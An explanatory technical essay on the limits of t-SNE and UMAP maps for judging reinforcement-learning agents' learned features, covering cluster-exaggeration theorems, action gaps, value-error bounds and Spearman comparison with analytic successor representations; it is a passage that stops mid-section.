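Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. It turns the distances between feature vectors into *affinities*, which measure how strongly two points count as neighbours, then searches for positions on a plane that give similar affinities. *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) gives the formulas, written here for n points, where d(i,j) is the distance between the feature vectors of points i and j.

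1. Compute the affinity of point i for every other point j:

   p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points k other than i, so the affinities of point i add up to 1. The width σᵢ sets how quickly affinity falls with distance.

2. Choose the widths. The user sets one number, the *perplexity*, which is roughly how many close neighbours each point should have. The program adjusts σᵢ until 2^H equals the perplexity, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i). A point with 30 equally strong neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30.

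3. Combine the two directions, so that each pair has one affinity: pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

4. Give every point a random position y near the centre of the plane, and compute affinities there with a different formula:

   qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹

   This sum runs over all pairs of different points.

5. Move the points in small steps to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of affinities, the Kullback–Leibler divergence: Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

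In an example with two clusters of three points each, the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters. With 2σ² = 4, the perplexity is 3.4, and each point has an affinity of 0.42 for each of the other two points in its cluster and 0.06 for each of the three points in the other cluster.

The formula in step 4 has a heavy tail, so affinity falls slowly with distance. The program has to place two points about 10 units apart to reduce their affinity to one hundredth of what it would be if they coincided. With the bell-shaped curve exp(−r²), 2.1 units would be enough. The heavy tail helps because a plane has much less room than a 256-dimensional space, but it also widens the gaps between clusters.

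Drawing close neighbours far apart raises the mismatch in step 5 much more than drawing distant points close together. The map therefore shows which points are neighbours more reliably than it shows the distances between points that aren't neighbours.

In the first few hundred steps, most t-SNE programs multiply all the pᵢⱼ by a constant, often 12. This *early exaggeration* strengthens the pull between neighbours, so they form tight groups while the groups can still move past one another.

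UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) also works from neighbours. It subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from all of that point's distances, so every point has at least one link of full strength, 1, and weaker links to its other near neighbours. UMAP then merges all the links into one weighted graph and arranges the graph on the plane by minimising a cross-entropy. One term of the cross-entropy penalises linked points that are too far apart, and another penalises unlinked points that are too close. The user sets the number of neighbours instead of a perplexity.

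### Real clusters do appear

t-SNE's reputation for finding clusters has mathematical support. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that during early exaggeration each real cluster shrinks exponentially fast on the map until it fits in a small ball. The ball is smaller when the cluster is better separated in the original data.

They argued only informally that two clusters would not shrink onto the same spot. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, supplied a proof for clusters that meet two conditions:

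- Within a cluster, the squared distances are all close to one value, b. None is below b/(1 + γ), and more than half of each point's distances to its fellow members are no larger than b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two values of b.

If the data meet both conditions for some γ, t-SNE with early exaggeration very probably separates every cluster, meaning that any two points in a cluster are at most half as far from each other on the map as either is from any point outside the cluster.

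The clusters can overlap a good deal and still qualify. For round clouds of normally distributed points in d dimensions, each with a radius of about d^½, the centres need to be only about d^¼ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 256 dimensions, that is a separation of 4 for clouds of radius 16.

In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) point out that these proofs cover only the early exaggeration stage, and mostly with settings that few people use. In their experiments, the map changed considerably after that stage. They also proved that for large sets of random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the map with the lowest possible mismatch puts nearly all the points in one tiny ball. In practice, t-SNE stops at a map that small changes can't improve, which may be more informative than the map with the lowest mismatch.

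All the positive results show that if the data has clusters, they will appear on the map. Someone looking at an agent's map has to reason in the other direction, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data.

### Weak clusters can give the same map

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a map can't tell its reader how strong the clusters in the data are. The key step is short. Add the same constant C to the squared distance between every pair of points. The top of the fraction in step 1 becomes

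exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ²), so it cancels. The affinities and the perplexity that the program computes from them stay the same, so the widths need no adjustment. From step 3 onwards, t-SNE works with the same numbers as before.

Points with these larger distances always exist. We can construct them by giving each point its own extra coordinate, which is √(C/2) for that point and 0 for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

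Adding 100 in the six-point example gives the following.

| | Original | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between clusters | 9 | 109 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Affinity p(j\|i) within a cluster | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Affinity p(j\|i) between clusters | 0.06 | 0.06 |

After the shift, a point is almost as far from its own cluster as from the other one, but t-SNE produces the same map, with the same gap between the clusters. The shift also preserves the order of the distances, so the rank correlation between the original and shifted distances would be perfect.

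The shifted points even count as well separated under Arora and colleagues' definition, which compares the gap between clusters with the variation in distances inside them, because here those distances don't vary. The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, since t-SNE finds the two groups in both datasets but its map doesn't show how different they are.

Bergam and colleagues prove a general result for any dataset with a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose score is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. They also describe a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 that is a best possible t-SNE map for a series of datasets whose own scores cover every value between 0 and 1.

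One test of t-SNE used measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. It compared them with an "impostor" dataset that kept the order of all the distances between cells but made the distances nearly equal. The two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, although the clusters in the impostor were far weaker.

An exact impostor for n points needs n − 1 dimensions. With vectors of 256 numbers, it can therefore include at most 257 states, enough for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze but not for thousands of recorded frames. In larger sets, noise can have nearly the same effect, because independent noise in many features adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the map hardly changed.

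The cancellation is not exact if the user first reduces the data with PCA, as many do, or uses UMAP. UMAP does its subtraction on unsquared distances, so adding a constant to the squared distances changes its links slightly. Bergam and colleagues tested both cases and still found similar maps for data with very different cluster strengths.

### Similar features can give different maps

The same cancellation makes t-SNE unstable for some data. Shrinking all the distances in a dataset and then adding a constant makes the points almost equally far apart, but t-SNE still has the same maps for them. This works for every dataset, so every map that t-SNE can produce is also a map of some nearly equidistant dataset. Bergam and colleagues conclude that any two t-SNE maps with the same number of points can come from two datasets with almost identical distances. When they changed the distances among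 200 equidistant points by no more than 1%, they got maps with very different shapes.

Images of a grid maze can come close to this case. If only the agent's marker moves, any two images differ in exactly two cells, the agent's position in each, so all the images are equally far apart whether the agent has moved one cell or nine. If a network's features stay nearly equidistant, tiny differences in distance could determine the whole map.

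Adding one point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds. When they added a single point at the average of the others, the two clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the original points are all about equally far apart. If their squared distances are about 1, the squared distance from each to the centre is only about ½. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, which reduces the affinity between points in the same cluster. PCA still separated the clouds with the extra point included. A single added point affected UMAP less, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

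A map without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the features have no clusters. This applies to the t-SNE map of the CoinRun agent, in which Zhang and colleagues found no clear clusters before they added their module.

Bergam and colleagues also proved a limit on how isolated a point can look on a t-SNE map. However extreme an outlier is in the data, the gap between it and the other points on the map can't exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest are less than one unit wide). This is because each point's affinities in step 1 add up to 1, so even a very remote point has neighbours that pull it in.

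In practice the gap was usually less than 0.2 times the width. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, including 50 fraudsters, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters with everyone else, while PCA kept most of them apart. UMAP tended to put outliers deep inside clusters. If an agent's features are badly wrong in a few rare states, the dots for those states may therefore appear among the dots for ordinary states.

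### How people misread the maps

These theorems concern the worst cases, but ordinary data can mislead too. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on simple artificial data whose structure they knew:

- They drew 500 random points from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. With a perplexity of 2, the map had dramatic clumps. With a perplexity of 30, the points were spread out evenly.
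- Two clusters looked about the same size although one was ten times as spread out as the other. This follows from step 2, since each point's width adapts to the density around it.
- They placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this well, but when each cluster had 200 points, none of the values they tried did.
- They ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. With a perplexity of 2, three of the maps had false breaks. With a perplexity of 50, all five looked the same.

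False breaks in a map matter when an agent moves through a corridor, because the agent's features may vary smoothly from one end to the other. Linderman and Steinerberger ran a standard t-SNE program on points along a straight line. The random starting positions left parts of the line tangled, and the later steps couldn't untangle them.

Structure that stays the same when a projection is repeated can still be false, as Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) found in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*. They ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some datasets the maps changed a lot between runs, and in one case so did the apparent number of clusters. On a plain three-dimensional cloud, the maps were nearly identical every time, but their dense and sparse patches came from noise in the sample. To expose such patches, they added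 a little noise to the data before each run and took the median position of each point. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false structure without much effect on standard measures of map quality.

Biologists use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) measured how much of the data's structure these maps lose. They listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data and on the map, then compared the lists using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The average was consistently above 0.7. A distance above 0.7 means that two lists of 30 share fewer than 14 cells. Chari and Pachter also ranked the types of cell by their distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings on the map and in the full data was 0.4 or less.

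Researchers often draw conclusions from properties that these maps preserve badly. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of a map, in 46 of the papers, was to compare clusters. Authors commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that don't preserve them. Some gave meaning to the axes of t-SNE or UMAP maps, or ran statistical tests on data they had already reduced. Many left out settings such as the perplexity. Most of these authors had probably used the defaults, but readers couldn't rule out that they had picked the settings that produced the most convenient picture.

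Cashman and colleagues also found many papers that coloured a map by known groups and took the visible separation as confirmation that the groups are distinct in the data. Colouring a map of an agent's features by position is the same procedure. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions instead, which for an agent would be a probe.

### The case for the maps

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) defend t-SNE and UMAP against criticism from Chari and Pachter. To show how arbitrary such maps can be, Chari and Pachter built a program that forces data into any chosen shape, such as an elephant. On two measures of how well a map preserves distances, the elephant did about as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP. Lause and colleagues reproduced this result but objected that neither measure tests whether a map shows groups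 of similar cells, which is mainly what biologists want to see.

They therefore measured what share of a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map were of its own type. The share was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets, and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Between 15% and 40% of the neighbours on the t-SNE and UMAP maps were also among the cell's ten nearest in the full data, compared with less than 5% for the other two. So t-SNE and UMAP often replace a cell's exact neighbours, but usually with cells of the same type.

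The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that find clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated them. This is good evidence that clusters on such maps often correspond to real groups. Even so, Lause and colleagues advise against measuring anything on a map and say researchers should check whatever they find there against the full data.

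They also found that the silhouette scores were much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the full data. Bergam and colleagues would call this exaggeration. Lause and colleagues suggest that distances in the full data are a poor guide because of the problems of high-dimensional space, and that preserving them may be undesirable.

Their argument is stronger for cells than for agents. A biologist's measurements of a cell are noisy, so a method that cancels noise may make the map more accurate. But an agent's feature vector is exactly what its readout receives. If the features of two rooms differ only slightly, the readout has to use that small difference, however wide the gap looks on the map.

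### What colour adds

In position colouring, the analyst, not the network, assigns the colours. A smooth change from red to blue across the map therefore shows that the features vary with position, but this does not show that the network learned to represent position or that the agent uses it.

In a maze seen from the agent's viewpoint, such a gradient can exist before training, because an untrained network tends to give similar views similar features.

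An untrained network could produce a gradient even in a grid seen from above, where the images may be equidistant. Convolutional layers scan an image in overlapping patches, so a marker in one cell affects some of the same units as a marker in the next cell. That can make the features for neighbouring cells slightly more alike than those for distant cells. The difference may be tiny compared with the distances themselves, but t-SNE removes any amount common to all the squared distances, so a faint gradient could fill the whole map.

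The palette can also create patterns. Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, explain that equal steps in the data don't look equal in a rainbow palette. Yellow stands out, while a wide range of greens looks almost uniform. This creates false boundaries in some places and hides variation in others, and the visual error can exceed 7% of the range of the data. Kovesi (2016), in *How to Design Good Colour Maps*, reports that some palettes can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the range.

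Suppose an agent's features change evenly along a corridor, and the analyst colours the dots by position with a rainbow palette. The dots form an even line, but a reader may see a yellow group, a green group and a blue group. Palettes with steady changes in lightness, such as viridis or batlow, avoid this.

Giving each room its own colour creates a sharp boundary at each doorway, even if the features change gradually there. The red, green, blue and yellow that Chua and colleagues used for their four rooms are also hard for some readers to distinguish. Crameri and colleagues estimate that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour-vision deficiency, most commonly one that affects red and green.

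### Checks before trusting a map

Several inexpensive checks follow from all this. Most need only the stored feature vectors.

1. Measure the clusters in the full vectors. Compute the silhouette score there, with the rooms as clusters, and the share of each state's nearest neighbours that are in the same room. Then shuffle the room labels among the states and compute both again, to see what chance alone would give.

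2. Make the same measurements for the untrained network and the raw images, with the same states and settings, as well as comparing their maps.

3. Draw the map with several perplexities, or several numbers of neighbours for UMAP, and publish the settings. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested perplexities between 5 and 50, and the value should be well below the number of states.

4. Repeat the projection with different random seeds, then with a little noise in the features or with some of the states left out. Clusters that disappear are not safe to interpret.

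5. Look at the map in a single colour before adding the others. If the groups are visible only in colour, the features may vary smoothly with position without forming clusters.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes a way to find out at which stage expected clusters were lost. The method checks the affinities between points before the program draws the map. *Precision* is the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label, and *recall* measures how many of the points with that label it is linked to. If both are high but the map has no clusters, the problem is in the drawing. If they are low, either the features lack the clusters or the perplexity is unsuitable.

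In the six-point example, precision is 0.83 before and after the shift because the affinities are the same. So although precision can explain a missing cluster, it can't replace the silhouette score of the full vectors as a measure of how strong a cluster is.

The fourth check changes only the projection's random seeds, so it does not replace retraining the agent from different random starts.

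## Why well-organised features can belong to a bad policy

An agent may act badly even if the map of its features distorts nothing, meaning that every cluster on the map is also in the full feature vectors and neighbouring places on the map have similar features. A few small calculations show why.

### The readout is not in the picture

Take a single state s and an agent with these successor features for its two actions:

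- ψ(s, left) = (1.0, 0.9)
- ψ(s, right) = (0.9, 1.0)

With the task vector w = (1, 0), left is worth 1.0 and right 0.9, so the greedy agent goes left. With w = (0, 1), it goes right. As in the horseshoe maze, changing w changes which way the agent goes but leaves the map the same.

A small error in w can be enough to make the agent choose the wrong action. The value of left minus the value of right is 0.1 × (w₁ − w₂), so the choice depends only on which weight is bigger. If the correct task vector is (0.52, 0.48) and the agent has learned (0.49, 0.51), each weight is off by only 0.03, but the agent goes right when it should go left. It will repeat the mistake in every state with a similar choice. An analyst who has the features can easily check for this by multiplying them by the agent's own w and seeing which actions get the highest values.

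### Exact features of a bad policy

Suppose two agents move in a corridor of three cells, numbered from left to right, with γ = 0.9. One agent always goes left and stays in cell 1 once it gets there. The other always goes right and stays in cell 3. Their successor representations (SRs) are as follows.

| Start | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | (10, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 8.1) |
| Cell 2 | (9, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 9) |
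| Cell 3 | (8.1, 0.9, 1) | (0, 0, 10) |

The 10 in the first row is the discounted total for an agent that never leaves cell 1. The always-left table is exact and orderly. The rows for neighbouring cells are about 1.4 apart, and the rows for the two ends are 2.3 apart. But if the goal is in cell 3, this agent never reaches it from cell 1 or cell 2.

The always-right policy is the best one for that goal, and its table is the mirror image of the first. The distances between its rows are the same, with cells 1 and 3 exchanged. Since t-SNE uses only these distances, the worst and best policies have the same possible maps, except that the colours of the two end cells are swapped.

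### Small differences between actions

An agent chooses an action by comparing the actions available in one state, but a map mostly shows how states differ from each other. A map that plots the features for one action at a time, as Chua and colleagues' maps do, doesn't show how actions compare within a state at all.

The two kinds of difference can be very unequal in size. In a grid maze with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, consider a cell 50 steps away:

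- The best action is worth 0.99⁴⁹ = 0.611.
- Bumping into a wall wastes one step, so it is worth 0.605.
- Walking the wrong way wastes two steps, so it is worth 0.599.

The agent's choice depends on differences of 0.006 and 0.012, while the values of different cells range from 0.61 to 1.

Trained networks have the same imbalance. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent trained on Seaquest with a variant of DQN. The average state value was about 15, but the average *action gap*, the difference between the best and second-best action values, was about 0.04. They note that a little noise in the updates can reorder the actions and abruptly change the policy. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) reports that small gaps are still common in deep reinforcement learning and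 describes a method that widens them, relative to the average value, in most of the games tested.

Features can predict state values perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a number line that can step up or down by 1. The value of a position depends only on its distance from the goal. If the goal is at 0, a feature that records this distance gives the exact optimal value of every position. But positions 3 and −3 have the same feature and need opposite actions. A map of this feature, coloured by value, would have a smooth gradient, even though a policy using only this feature could not choose the right action at both positions.

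Hyeon and colleagues tested the distinction in a 4 × 4 grid where an agent moves two cubes, which is small enough to compute everything exactly. They encoded the goal in many different ways. For each encoding Z they measured two kinds of lost information:

- I(V; G | S, Z) is what the goal G would still add about the optimal value V, given the state S and the encoding.
- I(A; G | S, Z) is what the goal would still add about the optimal action A.

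Both losses are zero if the encoding keeps everything relevant. The agent's success was much more closely related to the loss of action information than to the other loss. An encoding that kept only the target's direction, discarding its distance, did well, while one that kept only the optimal value did badly.

On larger simulated robot tasks, Hyeon and colleagues replaced goal encodings learned from values with encodings learned together with the policy. Success rose from 16% to 41% on one task with three cubes, and from 5% to 53% on a cube task with camera images. Policies that received the raw goal, with all its information, succeeded only 23% of the time on the three-cube task. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant detail, which makes intermediate goals hard to predict.

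Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived a formula for what errors in action values cost. It applies to agents that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy π₀. When the penalty's weight T is large, using estimated action values instead of π₀'s exact ones reduces the penalised return by approximately

(average squared error in the advantages) / 2T(1 − γ)

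The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the average value of the actions in that state, weighted by how often π₀ takes them. If the estimate is 5 too high for every action in a state, the error is harmless because the advantages don't change. If it is 0.1 too high for only one action, the error is harmful. A map coloured by value would make the harmless error much easier to see than the harmful one.

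### A few states can decide the return

Suppose two rooms of 50 cells each are joined by a one-cell doorway, and the goal is in the second room. An agent picks the right action everywhere except in the doorway, where it turns back. It is right in 100 of 101 cells, but it never reaches the goal from the first room.

On a map with one dot per cell, the fault involves only one dot. That dot may even be in the right place, because the mistake is in how the agent compares actions. If the dots come only from the agent's own runs, which all start in the first room, the second room is missing from the map, and the map may look tidier because there are fewer places to separate.

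In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) measured how unequally a policy's decisions contribute to its return. They ran trained policies many times, each time making the agent repeat its previous action in some states instead of following the policy. They ranked a state highly if following the policy there tended to go with success and repeating the previous action with failure. Then they had the agent follow the policy only in the top-ranked states and repeat its previous action everywhere else.

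For Atari games, a "state" here is a group of screens that look the same at very low resolution. In Breakout, the agent needed its own choices in only 10% of the states to recover 90% of its original score, although it spent 54% of its steps in those states. When the researchers ranked the states at random, it needed all of them. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, it needed 31% of the states. The proportion was much higher in some games, such as 95% in Riverraid. An average silhouette score gives every state on the map the same weight, so it doesn't reflect these differences.

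Pouget and colleagues compared a good and a bad CartPole policy and found that the two agreed on 80% of the actions in the most important 10% of states and differed mostly in less important ones. This complicates the argument, because training may get the critical decisions right first, in which case a bad policy's faults would be spread over many states instead of concentrated in one doorway. The comparison was preliminary and covered only one task.

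### When accurate values guarantee a good policy

A classic theorem does connect what a network computes to how well the agent acts. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that if every estimated action value is within ε of the optimal one, the greedy policy's return falls short of the best possible by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

To prove this, suppose the greedy agent picks action b when a is best. Then b's estimate is at least as high as a's. Each estimate is off by at most ε, so b's true value is at most 2ε below a's. The agent can make a mistake of this size at every step, and with discounting the losses add up to at most 2ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the bound.

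With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2. If the best possible return is 1 and no reward is negative, an agent that never collects any reward loses at most 1, so the theorem does not rule out any policy. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, every action value would have to be accurate to within 0.0005.

Agents often do much better than the bound, because an error matters only if it changes which action has the highest estimated value. In the grid maze above, if no cell is more than 50 steps from the goal, the value of the best action is at least 0.006 higher than that of any worse action. Estimates accurate to within 0.003 therefore give an optimal policy. At the same accuracy, the theorem's bound permits a loss of 0.6, which is nearly the whole return from the farthest cell.

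Later bounds take these gaps into account. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses agents that learn state values and choose actions with a model of the environment. If near-ties between the best and second-best actions are rare, an error of size Λ leads to choices whose loss is on the order of Λ^(1 + α/p). The exponent α is larger when near-ties are rarer, and p depends on how the errors are averaged. When both are 1, halving the error cuts this loss to a quarter.

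An agent can also fail completely with only a small loss in return, as Singh and Yee warn. With γ = 0.9 and a goal 50 steps away, the best possible return is 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.006, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses only that much. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) states more generally that the difference in value between reaching and missing a goal shrinks in proportion to γ raised to the number of steps remaining, so modest errors can hide it.

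All these guarantees concern the accuracy of the action values after the readout. Tidy features may make accurate values easier to learn, but the guarantees don't require tidiness.

### Good features can still leave a long search

Even if some readout would turn the features into good actions, the agent still has to find it. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that finding it can take an impractically large number of runs.

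In one example, an agent chooses between two branches at each level of a tree, and only one of the final states has a reward. A tree with 50 levels has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, final states. An agent with no hint about where the reward is must try a large share of them to find it.

The features in this example are good by a common standard, since a simple linear readout can compute nearly correct values from them:

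1. Give every state a random vector of length 1 with d entries. If d is large enough, any two of these vectors are almost at right angles, so their dot product is close to 0. The dot product of a vector with itself is 1.
2. At each level, use the vector of the state on the path to the reward as the readout's weights.
3. The readout then gives about 1 for that state and nearly 0 for all the others, which is correct to within a small error δ. The number of entries needed grows only in proportion to the number of levels divided by δ².

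The second step, choosing those weights, requires knowing where the reward is. Du and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed is at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2^H for a tree with H levels, and exp(dδ²/16). This holds even if the agent knows in advance where every action leads. They prove in a second theorem that the search can still be exponentially long when a linear readout can choose the optimal action in every state by a clear margin.

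A map of these random vectors would have no clusters, but organising the features by position in the tree wouldn't help the agent find the reward, because the features would be the same wherever the reward was.

Du and colleagues did not settle what happens when a linear readout can give the optimal action values exactly. Weisz and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that learning can still take exponentially long. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) extended this result in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* to tasks where the best action is always better than the others by at least a fixed amount.

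These are worst cases, and fairly small changes to the problem avoid them. Du and colleagues note that few runs are enough if the values are exactly linear and nothing in the environment is random, or if the agent can watch an expert whose policy is linear in the features. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) adds the case where the agent can return to states it has already visited. In all of these cases, something besides the features makes it possible to learn from few runs.

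### One step from a poor policy

Many practical tasks are also far easier than finding one reward among trillions of states. In some of them, an agent can act well using accurate values for a very poor policy. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) proves this for environments without randomness where the only reward is for reaching a goal.

Let V(s) be the value of state s under some reference policy, such as choosing actions at random. V(s) is an average over the actions that the policy might take, so the best action is worth at least V(s). If that action doesn't reach the goal immediately, it leads to a state s′ and is worth γV(s′). Therefore

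V(s′) ≥ V(s) / γ

With γ = 0.9, an agent that acts greedily on these values moves at every step to a state whose value is at least 11% higher. The values can't grow for ever, so the agent must reach the goal. In the horseshoe maze, the coin-tosser's values are 0.43 in A, 0.52 in B and 0.74 in C, so moving to the higher value each time leads straight to D.

The argument fails if V(s) is 0, so the reference policy must have some chance of reaching the goal. The always-left policy in the three-cell corridor has no chance of doing so from cells 1 or 2. With a reward of 1 for being in cell 3, its values are 0, 0 and 1. An agent acting greedily on these values would go right from cell 2, but in cell 1 both actions are worth 0, so it has no reason to prefer either.

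Côté-Gauthier and colleagues built agents on this principle for a maze with 84 free cells. They computed the successor features of a random walk from the maze's transitions, so the agents mainly had to learn the task vector w. When the goal moved, these agents soon recovered nearly the maximum return, while Simple SF and DQN lost most of their return at each change. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because one version of their agent started with a complete record of the maze's transitions and the other received the number of its cell instead of an image.

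The maze example is a good argument for taking organised features seriously. The features describe a random walk, which is a very poor policy, but they vary smoothly along the maze's paths, so a map of them coloured by position would probably be tidy. In this maze, acting greedily on the random walk's exact values takes the agent along a shortest path from every cell.

Acting greedily on a random walk's values can fail when rewards can be negative. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues describe a mouse that can reach its cheese only through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides. The cheese gives a reward of 1 and the lava gives −1. Even if the corridor is only one cell long, a random walker in that cell steps into the lava half the time and onto the cheese a quarter of the time, so the cell's value is below −0.25. Although its features describe the environment perfectly, a mouse that acts greedily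 on these values avoids the corridor and never reaches the cheese.

One greedy step is often enough outside such examples too. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, computed exact values for 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen and a set of gridworlds. In 104 of them, acting greedily on the random policy's values was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) reports that one greedy step also approximately solved more than half of the environments when they sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one.

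### Good policies with untidy maps

It is easier to construct the converse case, in which a good policy has poorly organised features. An agent needs features that let its readout distinguish states that call for different actions, and this doesn't require neighbouring places to have similar features.

Features that record only which of four directions is best are ideal for acting. But cells from all over the maze share the same vector, so the map has just four points, each with a mix of position colours. A more extreme example is possible in Du and colleagues' tree, where one action can have the feature +1 and the other −1 in every state. These features contain no information about the state, but a readout with one suitable weight per level still follows the path to the reward.

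Random features can also support a perfect policy. If each of a maze's 100 cells has a random vector of 256 numbers, fitting a linear readout to the optimal values for each action means solving 100 equations with 256 unknowns, and an exact solution almost certainly exists. A map of these features would be a shapeless cloud with its colours mixed. Experiments with random codes confirm that agents can learn from them, but learning about one cell doesn't help the agent in the next, so it may have to visit every cell before it acts well in all of them.

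## Rank correlation with an analytically computed target

In a small maze, the maze's rules and the agent's policy together determine the successor representation (SR) exactly. A researcher can therefore use the SR as an *analytic target*, a set of correct numbers to compare with the learned features, which a map doesn't provide. Chua and colleagues made this comparison for the six kinds of agent whose maps and returns they published, so we can check whether it predicts returns any better than the maps do.

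### How the comparison works

1. List the states. In the grid mazes of Chua and colleagues, the agent turns as well as moving forward, so each state combines a position and a heading.

2. Work out T, the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step. This takes the maze's rules and the agent's probability of choosing each action, including its random exploratory ones.

3. Compute SR = (I − γT)⁻¹. If runs never end, every row should add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is an easy way to catch mistakes.

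4. Pair the learned features with the entries of the SR.

5. For each position, compute the rank correlation between the features and the matching row of the SR, then average over positions.

6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with the untrained network and the same target. An untrained agent has a different policy and so a different SR. If the target changes too, a higher score after training doesn't show that the features improved.

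The rank correlation in step 5 is Spearman's coefficient. It replaces each number with its rank in its own list and measures how well the ranks agree. If no numbers are tied,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

where n is the number of entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. The coefficient is 1 if the two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

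In the three-cell corridor, the always-left agent's SR row for cell 3 is (8.1, 0.9, 1.0). Two sets of learned features compare with it as follows, with ranks in brackets.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Σd² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 8.1 (3) | 0.9 (1) | 1.0 (2) | | |
| Network X | 0.5 (3) | 0.2 (1) | 0.4 (2) | 0 | 1 |
| Network Y | 0.5 (3) | 0.4 (2) | 0.2 (1) | 2 | 0.5 |

Chua and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient because the entries of an SR are not normally distributed. A few are large and most are small, so the large ones dominate Pearson's coefficient, which uses the values themselves. Pearson's coefficient is nearly the same for network X (0.76) and network Y (0.75) because both give cell 1 the highest value. Spearman's coefficient is half as large for network Y as for network X, although the two entries that network Y puts in the wrong order differ by only 0.1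 in the target.

### Which feature belongs to which state?

The fourth step is difficult because an SR has one entry per state, while a network's successor features (SFs) are 256 unlabelled numbers. Shuffling the features and the task vector w in the same way could change the correlation while leaving the agent's action values identical. Chua and colleagues say they compared each position and heading with the SR, but they don't give a rule for pairing the entries.

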